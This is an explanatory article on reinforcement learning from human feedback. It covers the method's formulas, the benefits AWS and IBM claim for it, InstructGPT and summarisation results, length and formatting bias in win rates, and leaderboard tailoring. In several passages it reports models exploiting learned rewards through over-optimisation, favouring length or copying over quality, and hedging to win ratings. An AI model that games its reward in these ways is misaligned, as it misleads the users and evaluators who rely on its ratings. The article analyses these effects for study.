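# The claimed benefits of reinforcement learning from human feedback and the evidence for them

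## What RLHF is and which benefits are claimed for it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers collect human judgements of the model's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then train the first model to score well on the predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) scaled the idea up to modern neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and picked the better clip in each pair. OpenAI and others then applied the method to language models, and it became widely known after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Introductions for a general audience now credit RLHF with improving performance, making it possible to train for qualities too complex to write down, and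 increasing user satisfaction.

### From text predictor to assistant

A language model begins as a base model, a network that has learned from trillions of words of text to predict what comes next. It continues text. Nothing in that training separates an answer to a question from any other plausible continuation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook whose current version dates from November 2026, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model made by Meta. The prompt is an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, then a senator from Arizona, and some lines later it has reached the rights of plant breeders. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of the accompanying course, sets beside this the output of Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model: one sentence naming Bush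 and one giving his dates in office. The knowledge was there before; the tuning changed what the model did with it. (Tülu 3's developers used several kinds of training, so the contrast illustrates their joint effect and not that of RLHF alone.)

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and the team trained the base model to imitate these answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), used about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used rankings on some 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an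 answer and returns a single number.

The last stage was reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model wrote an answer to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the fine-tuned model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to make high-scoring answers more likely. The 31,000 prompts in this stage had no human labels. Using the reward model in place of raters makes the method affordable, but also makes it depend on how well the reward model predicts the raters' judgments.

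Raters compare answers because comparing is easier than the alternatives. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. But a comparison only indicates which answer is better, and both may be wrong.

### The formulas

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

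P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means choosing the weights that make the raters' choices most probable. Since the formula uses only differences, rewards have no natural zero, and a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the better option is obvious.

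The reinforcement learning stage then maximises reward minus a penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective in the form that most later work uses:

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

The starting model is normally the one produced by SFT. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, averaged over the answers the trained model now gives. The weight β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Without a penalty, training would push the model towards unfamiliar outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly (over-optimisation), and the model would tend to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

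This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible model gives an answer y the probability

new(y) = old(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take a prompt with just two possible answers. The better one has reward 1 and a starting probability of 20%, the worse one has reward 0 and a starting probability of 80%, and β is 0.5. The better answer gets 0.2 × exp(2), about 1.48. The worse gets 0.8 × exp(0), which is 0.8. Dividing each by their sum, 2.28, puts the better answer at about 65% and the worse at 35%.

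The solution stops at 65% because beyond that point the added penalty outweighs the added reward. Always giving the better answer would earn a reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.80, for a net score just under 0.20. That is slightly worse than not training at all, which scores exactly 0.20, while the 65% solution scores 0.41. Lowering β to 0.1 weakens the penalty and raises the better answer's probability above 99.9%, while raising β to 1 limits it to 40%. The formula also multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so an answer that model would never give stays at zero however high its reward. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula gives a reason to expect RLHF to be better at bringing out what a model can already produce than at adding anything new.

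### The three claims

*What is RLHF?*, an introduction for customers of Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), lists each of the three benefits under its own heading. It gives no measurements for any of them and ends by offering a paid service for collecting human feedback.

Under "Enhances AI performance", AWS writes that RLHF makes a model "more accurate" and that human feedback "significantly enhances model performance compared to its initial state". Its example is machine translation, where a model may produce text that is technically correct but sounds unnatural, and further training on human scores makes it read better. This example does not show greater accuracy, because if the translation was already correct, the training only made readers like it more, and accuracy and reader preference need separate evidence.

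AWS heads its second claim "Introduces complex training parameters", using "parameters" to mean criteria for judging outputs rather than model weights, the usual meaning, or training settings such as β. Its example is the mood of a piece of music. Key and tempo are measurable and hint at mood, but no formula built from them captures it, whereas people can listen to machine-made pieces and label how moody each one is. Despite the heading, RLHF does not introduce such criteria. Listeners already had opinions about mood, and RLHF gives developers a way to train on them. Bergmann's *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?*, the equivalent introduction from IBM, makes the same claim more clearly by pointing out that nobody can define "funny" in mathematical terms, but anyone can rate a joke.

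On user satisfaction, AWS argues that an accurate model may still not seem human, and that reinforcement learning guides it towards "the best, most engaging response for human users". In its example of a chatbot asked about the weather, one reply lists temperature, cloud and humidity, while the other puts roughly the same facts into a chatty sentence and adds that the air might seem thicker. AWS assumes users will be happier with the second. Some surely would be, but someone deciding whether to take a coat might prefer the first. "Best" and "most engaging" are also different goals, since a model can become more engaging without becoming more useful. AWS also describes users rating the responses they prefer, whereas the comparisons used to train InstructGPT came from contractors working through other people's prompts.

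### Errors in popular accounts

OpenAI Five and DeepMind's AlphaStar, two game-playing systems from 2019, were not trained by RLHF, although Bergmann lists them as if they were. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2, and AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI Five learned by playing against itself, 80% of the time against its current version and 20% against older ones. At the start of the project, the team used its own knowledge of the game to set the rewards, including 5 points for winning, −1 when a hero dies and 0.006 for each unit of gold. Those rewards reflected human judgement, but no one compared samples of the system's play to train a reward model. The only data from human games affected which items the heroes bought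 during training.

AlphaStar comes closer to RLHF, because it did learn from people. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it first imitated 971,000 recorded human games. It then played against a league of other agents for a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with extra rewards for following build orders taken from human games and a penalty for straying from the imitation model. This is much like RLHF for language models, which also starts with imitation and then penalizes drift. But AlphaStar's training lacked the human feedback that gives RLHF its name, because people supplied games to copy and never rated what AlphaStar did. Vinyals and colleagues treat learning a reward from human preferences as other researchers' work, and describe OpenAI Five's rewards as "handcrafted".

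Superhuman play at Dota 2 shows how far reinforcement learning can go when designers can write down the reward. A game has a clear winner, so nobody needs human ratings to train a system to play it. The result therefore does not support the claim that human feedback improves performance, still less the claim about criteria that cannot be defined.

The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues reduced the cost of feedback by training agents on a learned reward, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the agents did. Bergmann also says the paper introduced PPO and credits PPO with reducing this cost, but the paper used advantage actor-critic for the Atari games and trust region policy optimization for the robots.

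AWS makes two errors in describing the RLHF procedure. It presents retrieval-augmented generation as a way to fine-tune a model, but that technique looks up documents and adds them to the prompt without changing the model's weights. Its account of the last stage of RLHF describes a different technique, in which the model considers a series of responses before replying and picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

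### Alternatives to RLHF

The process AWS describes is best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. The model's weights don't change, so this isn't reinforcement learning, but each reply takes n times as much compute to generate. In the example with two answers, where the better one has a 20% chance on each try, five independent tries include it at least once 67% of the time, which is about the rate RLHF achieved with β at 0.5. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the top-scoring answers, a variant called rejection sampling, so that the extra answers are generated only during training.

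Direct preference optimisation (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The optimal-policy formula gives the best model for a given reward, and DPO rearranges it to recover the reward from the model. The reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. In the example, the better answer went from 20% to 65%, which gives 0.59, and the worse from 80% to 35%, which gives −0.41. The difference is 1, which matches the example's original gap in reward. Since Bradley–Terry depends only on the difference, the constant drops out, and developers can adjust the language model directly until its probabilities account for the raters' choices. Usage of the term "RLHF" varies, and *Reinforcement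 Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024, revised in 2026), counts DPO among RLHF methods, so a result reported for "RLHF" may come from a model that was never trained with reinforcement learning.

Both of these methods change what developers do with human judgements. AI feedback instead replaces the human rater with a language model, which compares the answers, usually following written instructions about what to favour. The later steps can stay the same. Developers often combine AI feedback with DPO, and the resulting method uses neither reinforcement learning nor human feedback.

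Verifiable rewards come from a program instead of opinions. The program checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution, or whether code passes its tests, and the model trains on the result by reinforcement learning. These rewards are harder to exploit than a learned reward, though a test can still miss a fault. They are available only where someone can write such a check, so not for the mood of a piece of music, for example.

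### Human feedback in the models of 2026

In 2023, people used "RLHF" for nearly everything developers did to a base model. Lambert now describes it as one part of a longer process called post-training, alongside SFT and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. In his account, SFT teaches the format of question and answer. Training on preferences mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and improves capability to a lesser extent. Verifiable rewards improve performance on tasks whose answers can be checked. In his 2026 lecture, he says developers are using more computation on every stage, shifting the balance towards verifiable rewards, and have recently moved to training models as agents that work over many steps.

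Lambert says that much of the remaining preference data is now AI feedback, but he writes in his chapter on preference data that the exact balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is not publicly known. Human comparisons are expensive. He puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000, with deliveries typically spread over six weeks. Many new teams skip human comparisons and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. The other main use of human effort today is writing prompts and working on tasks at the limit of what models can do, which does not involve rating outputs.

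A leading model of 2026 therefore reflects several kinds of training, so its quality alone is not evidence that any one of them works. Crediting human feedback with a gain requires a comparison that isolates its effect.

### Questions to ask of a claimed gain

Any claim that RLHF improved a model depends on what the RLHF model was compared with. AWS's phrase "compared to its initial state" could mean the base model, which barely answers questions, or the model after SFT, which does. If it means the base model, the improvement includes everything the model learned from the example answers during SFT. Even if the RLHF model clearly beats the SFT model, best-of-n or DPO might have achieved as much with fewer resources.

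How two models rank can also depend on whether they are judged by paid raters, users, another language model or an answer key. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had not written the prompts and could misread what the writer wanted. Raters who resemble the people who supplied the training data also tend to favour the model, because it was trained to suit people like them.

The benefits of RLHF may depend on the task. More than half of the prompts used for InstructGPT asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where there is little to measure besides what readers prefer. A gain on those tasks may not carry over to arithmetic, where a reader can prefer a wrong answer because it is better explained.

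## Performance as human preference: what win rates show

The usual evidence that RLHF improves performance is a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which judges prefer one model's output to another's. A win rate of 50% means no difference. Getting from a high win rate to "this model performs better" takes three premises:

1. Raters prefer the RLHF model's outputs.
2. They prefer them because the outputs are better, and not because they are, say, longer.
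3. Other people, with other prompts, would prefer them too.

Good evidence that raters prefer longer, tidier answers goes back to 2020. The reason for this preference is harder to establish, because better answers are often longer and tidier too.

### InstructGPT's results

Ouyang and colleagues recruited about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. These contractors supplied the training data and also judged the finished models. The training prompts came mostly from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT, and the test prompts came from other customers of the same kind.

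Raters ranked GPT-3, the base model, last. Putting a few worked examples in front of the prompt improved it a good deal, SFT improved it further, and RLHF after SFT did best. Raters even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (weights), to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the small model had been through both SFT and RLHF, so this comparison doesn't measure how much RLHF added.

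The tuning took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second, while SFT took 4.9 and the RLHF model took 60. These figures don't include the contractors' pay. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, further work of this kind would be more cost-effective than training larger models.

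### A stronger baseline, a smaller win

InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 is the figure usually quoted from the study. The team also compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions. The results are easier to compare as odds, the number of wins for each loss. The logarithm of the odds is the gap in reward between the two models under the Bradley–Terry formula.

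| InstructGPT (175B) against | Win rate | Odds | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% | 5.7 to 1 | 1.73 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% | 3.8 to 1 | 1.32 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% | 3.5 to 1 | 1.27 |
| SFT model | 73.4 ± 2% | 2.8 to 1 | 1.01 |
| GPT-3 with worked examples | 71 ± 4% | 2.4 to 1 | 0.90 |

Two of the researchers competed to find the best worked examples. Each spent an hour looking, and the set that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score won. Using those examples cut the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT by about half, from 1.73 to 0.90.

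The SFT model's row is the relevant one for the effect of RLHF itself. The team had chosen which version of the model to use by its reward-model score, which makes it a fair opponent. InstructGPT won 2.8 times for each loss, a solid gain but half the odds of the headline comparison. The table seems to put SFT slightly below GPT-3 with worked examples, the reverse of their order in the ladder, which comes from comparing every model with the same opponent. The margins of error overlap, so these two rows are not enough to settle the order.

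FLAN and T0 show how much the choice of prompts matters. Each trained on about a million examples and still lost to the SFT model, which had 13,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public collections favour tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Those made up about 18% of what customers asked for. The SFT model had trained on the kinds of requests customers made, so it had an advantage before any RLHF.

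Two models' win rates against a shared opponent also only roughly predict how they compare with each other. Against the SFT model, the FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons and InstructGPT won 73.4%. From these rates, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that InstructGPT should beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but it won 78%. The reward gaps in the table are therefore rough guides.

### Summaries that beat the ones people wrote

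In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, published two years before InstructGPT, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the same method to a single task, summarising Reddit posts. They first trained a supervised model to imitate the short summaries that users had written of their own posts, then collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries for the RLHF stage.

Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the post authors' own summaries 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times larger, the figure was 43%. That is about what one would expect from imitation, since training a model to copy the authors' summaries may bring it up to their quality but doesn't train it to exceed that quality. Training on comparisons doesn't have this limit, because a rater can recognise a summary that is better than the author's.

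The raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback earned a 7 on 45% of its summaries, against 20% for a supervised model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit users who had summarized their own posts. The improvement was therefore visible on an absolute scale too. But the Reddit users wrote hasty summaries that were easy to beat, so this result doesn't show that the model would outscore a careful editor.

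Work from the previous year gives reason for caution about what raters reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) also found that raters preferred its model's summaries to human-written ones, but not to a copy of the text's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters looked for copied text as a quick way to check accuracy. If so, the raters were rewarding copying as a sign of quality, though a model can copy text without producing a good summary.

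### How much of the gain is length

RLHF tends to make answers longer. Stiennon and colleagues noticed this in their models' summaries and corrected for it statistically. The correction lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate by about 5 percentage points, but the model still beat the human-written reference summaries about 65% of the time. In that study, length explained some of the preference but not most of it.

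In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that length played a much larger role on three other datasets. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO and grouped the outputs by length in tokens (word fragments). If RLHF improves answers in ways other than length, rewards should rise within each group, and they did, but often by very little.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
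|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Long answers to questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
| Source of preferences | Human raters | Upvotes | Generated by a model |
| Average length before and after RLHF (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

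The last row is from an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with the formula 1 − |length / L − 1|, which is highest when an answer's length equals a target L. The formula does not depend on what an answer says, yet training on it gave almost the same win rates as training on the learned reward.

The judges here were language models prompted to imitate human annotators. They may themselves have favored longer answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. The longest of eight answers sampled from the SFT model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, even though these answers averaged 141 tokens and the length-trained model's averaged 118. Training for length had evidently changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues guess that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add more description instead.

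Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, later found that this works only for a while. They trained on a length-only reward for up to 5,000 steps, whereas Singhal and colleagues had stopped at 400 or fewer. Quality, as measured by a larger reward model trained on AI feedback, rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily. It kept rising when they also penalised repetition and rewarded relevance to the question. This suggests that length can improve an answer if it stays on topic.

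A slight human preference for longer answers can become a strong one in the trained model. In the WebGPT data, guessing that the rater chose the longer answer is right only 55.7% of the time, but the scores from the reward model fitted to those choices had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward model learns. Its predictions had low confidence for most of the comparisons, and the few it predicted confidently were largely ones where the longer answer had won. Reinforcement learning then favoured length because it was the feature rewarded most reliably.

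RLHF does not have to make answers longer. On the Stack dataset, researchers removed examples until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, then retrained. The new model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before any RLHF, and won 57% of comparisons with standard RLHF. The same change on RLCD produced a model that won only 44%. On WebGPT, the rebalanced reward model predicted raters' choices barely better than chance, which suggests that it could learn little besides length from that data.

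### Formatting and public leaderboards

Since 2023, the best-known win rates have come from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), a public website. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into scores, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. The models differ in far more than whether they had RLHF, so the leaderboard can't measure its benefit. As evidence of human preference, though, it has two advantages over paid raters: the voters write their own prompts, and there are millions of votes.

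In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction they called style control. It adds a term to the usual formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ × s),

where s is the difference in style between the answers and γ, estimated from the votes, is the weight voters give it. For length, s is the difference divided by the total. Twenty extra tokens count for 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. The correction also covers headers, bold text and lists, each with its own weight.

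Length mattered most. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added corrections for emoji and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for loading time.

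The effect of style varies with the setting. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a small experiment with 795 votes, lists and bold text influenced votes more than length did, and controlling for style narrowed the spread between ten models from 365 points to 208. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest preference for longer answers in a set of human preference data, and little influence from politeness or positive tone individually. In *SocialArena* (2026), which tested role-playing, length made almost no difference, and the longer answer won 51% of comparisons. The answers were short, and raters had to apply detailed criteria and justify every choice, which probably reduced snap judgements.

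It is still unclear whether style control removes a bias or discards real information about quality, because a step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and may also make it better. The most thorough study of this question, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. After controlling for the other measured features, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, compared with 17% for variety of vocabulary and 8% for length. These effects are small on any single vote, since 11% higher odds in an evenly matched pair means winning 52.6% of the time instead of 50%. But correcting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more in the ranking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b dropped 48 places and its GPT-5.3 climbed 43.

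Correcting the French ranking for style did not make it agree better with tests of capability, as it should have if style were merely a distraction. The ranking's correlation with one broad index of such tests was 0.72 before correction, 0.70 after correcting for formatting and 0.64 after the full correction. Correcting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven measures tried, though every difference was within the margin of error. There was one hint that formatting works partly through first impressions. Bold text went with 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange but only 3% when they had continued the conversation, while the figure for vocabulary hardly changed. But people choose whether to continue, and those who do may differ in other ways. As Zilinskas and colleagues note, answering the question properly requires an experiment that changes the presentation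 and keeps the content fixed.

### Aiming at the leaderboard

Developers have also learned to tailor their models to win votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the published score by about 100 points, a lead that corresponds to a 64% win rate. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, but they disclose this interest and their analysis covers about two million votes.

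Singh and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, which is built from Arena prompts. Training on prompts like those in the test raised the win rate from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix.

Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard from the one it released. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. They promised to add the released version. Training a model to win human votes is legitimate, and RLHF does it by design. An RLHF model should therefore perform better on win rates than on other tests when the judges are similar to the people who supplied its training feedback.

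### Other raters and other prompts

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of its own raters. They hired a second group from the same suppliers, without the screening test, who had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. In a related test, the team trained reward models on four-fifths of the raters and had them predict the choices of the remaining fifth. They were right 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters whose data they had seen. (How often the raters agreed with one another is a separate question, which matters more for complex criteria.)

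Another worry was that customers had written the prompts for a model that follows instructions, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. So the team repeated the comparison with prompts customers had sent to GPT-3. The results barely changed, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

These checks make it unlikely that the preference was peculiar to 40 people, but they don't show that a much wider population shares it. Both groups did the same kind of paid work for the same firms, and over 96% of the data was in English. The customers had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own staff and their contacts.

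OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* also reports a test on news articles. The models had learned from feedback on Reddit posts only and received no further training for the test. Raters scored the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries above the human-written ones that came with the articles, even after a correction for length. The model had therefore learned something about summarising that was not specific to Reddit.

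There is also some evidence that separate crowds want similar things. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French ranking with LMArena's for the 49 models that appear in both and found a correlation of 0.79, which is high for two sites with different visitors and largely different languages. Both sites draw volunteers who are curious enough about AI to compare chatbots, so it is unclear how far the agreement extends to people who just want to get something done.

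### What a win rate cannot show

Even if all three premises hold, a win rate shows only which model is better and how consistently raters notice. A model that is very slightly better than another on every prompt wins 100% of the time if raters always notice the difference. A model that is far better on 30% of prompts and no different on the rest wins 65% of the time if ties are split evenly, though most users would gain more from that improvement. Rater errors also affect the win rate. If raters answer at random a tenth of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, even a model that is better on every prompt can't exceed 95%.

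An answer can win a comparison and still be poor. Ouyang and colleagues give two replies to the question of what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3 writes that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and will pull the cannonball in. InstructGPT writes that nobody can accurately predict the outcome, lists the factors involved, and eventually mentions that the ball might obliterate the pumpkin. Most people would pick the second reply, but it is a poor answer to an easy question. The researchers suspect that InstructGPT hedges partly because they told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

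Asking judges for an absolute verdict helps, but those verdicts shift over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed. For fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. Among voters who picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share stayed flat. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote.

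Over the same period, the models on offer became much better. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would beat a typical one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes across the whole site at the start and 20.6% at the end, because people had raised their standards about as fast as the models improved. Developers who train on such labels can partly correct for this by having people judge a fixed set of old models in each period. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models as a baseline, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 percentage points to 0.19.

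## How much of the gain needs reinforcement learning or human feedback

When a model that went through RLHF beats one that did not, up to three things may have changed. The developers tuned the model at all. They taught it with judgements of answers as well as examples to copy. And they applied those judgements through reinforcement learning, with people as the judges. InstructGPT's 73% win rate over its SFT model sets aside the first change but still mixes the other two. Telling them apart takes narrower comparisons:

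| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| Base model and SFT model | Tuning at all |
| SFT model with and without best-of-n | Use of judgements, with no further training of the model |
| DPO and reinforcement learning on the same comparisons | Reinforcement learning |
| Human and AI judges with the same algorithm | Whether the judge is a person |

### The dispute over ChatGPT

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Some people in AI safety thought this research had made AI more profitable and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. Christiano answered that RLHF had mattered little to profits so far, because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious problems. Oliver Habryka objected in the comments that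 RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and therefore explained most of ChatGPT's success.

Habryka's comparison of GPT-3 with ChatGPT doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI had also improved the underlying model, introduced SFT and put the result on a free chat page. Christiano looked instead at text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two successive models that OpenAI offered to developers. Only text-davinci-003 was trained with reinforcement learning, and the head-to-head comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest difference. He thought ChatGPT became popular because OpenAI had trained it for conversation, anyone could use it, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. In his view, supervised training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

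Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares this pair, though Scale had supplied the human feedback for 003 and had an interest in the result. With four worked examples in the prompt, 003 classified 87.2% of 250 Yelp reviews correctly and 002 classified 91.6%, a difference of eleven reviews. Without examples, 003 was more than 30% more accurate than 002 and about as accurate as 002 had been with examples. 003 could also write rhyming poems, which 002 mostly failed to do. Its summaries were about 65% longer, and when asked for a single sentence, it averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for 002.

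On the reviews, reinforcement learning helped about as much as four examples in the prompt would have. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, made a similar point about the new model, 003. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* quotes him as writing that it scored higher on preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than the underlying model.

But 002 also learned from human feedback, though not by reinforcement learning. According to Scale AI, OpenAI trained it to imitate human-written answers and samples from its own models that had scored highly. The modest gap between 002 and 003 is therefore evidence that reinforcement learning added little to that training, but not that human judgements added little.

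Later in the discussion, Habryka pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot for its Bing search engine. Outsiders had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and it misbehaved so badly that he considered it useless as a product. One reply blamed poor training data, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that even 002 did not. Another commenter guessed that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but does more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones. If so, average win rates would understate RLHF's value to a company worried about its reputation. Nobody could settle the matter, because no version of ChatGPT trained by imitation alone had been released on the same page for comparison.

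### What a thousand examples can do

The best-known test of imitation came a few months later. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. They were testing what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities as a base model and that tuning only teaches it which format and style to use with people. If that is right, a small number of good examples should be enough.

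Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as the other model's in 65% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4.

LIMA's win over DaVinci003 does not show that a thousand examples can replace RLHF. The two models had different base models, and LLaMA may have been a better starting point. Zhou and colleagues also did not apply RLHF to LIMA, so the study does not estimate what RLHF would have added. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is cleaner, because Alpaca had the same base model as LIMA but was trained on 52,000 examples. LIMA also beat Alpaca, which suggests that the quality of examples matters more than their number.

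Experiments on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model support this. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 2,000 answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, with and without filters for quality and style. Filtering raised the average helpfulness rating from ChatGPT by half a point on a six-point scale. More varied prompts also helped, while adding more of the same kind of data did little.

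LIMA's training also used human preferences. Its 400 Stack Exchange answers were the top answers to their questions, and each had a score of at least 10 from the site's voters. Its 150 Reddit stories came from among the most upvoted posts. Imitating answers chosen this way is close to rejection sampling, with the voters in place of the reward model. LIMA did without reinforcement learning and the cost of hiring raters.

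LIMA also showed signs of the weakness the commenter had suspected. When the researchers graded 50 of its answers themselves, half were excellent and six failed to do what the prompt asked. LIMA's training data included only 13 examples of how to handle a toxic or malicious request. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten written with malicious intent.

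### Learning from judgements on unfamiliar prompts

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT, best-of-16 and RLHF with PPO, all starting from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. LIMA's comparison with text-davinci-003 did not hold the base model fixed in this way. Best-of-16 uses the reward model to choose among 16 responses but does not train on it, so it helps show whether a gain comes from having preference judgements or from reinforcement learning.

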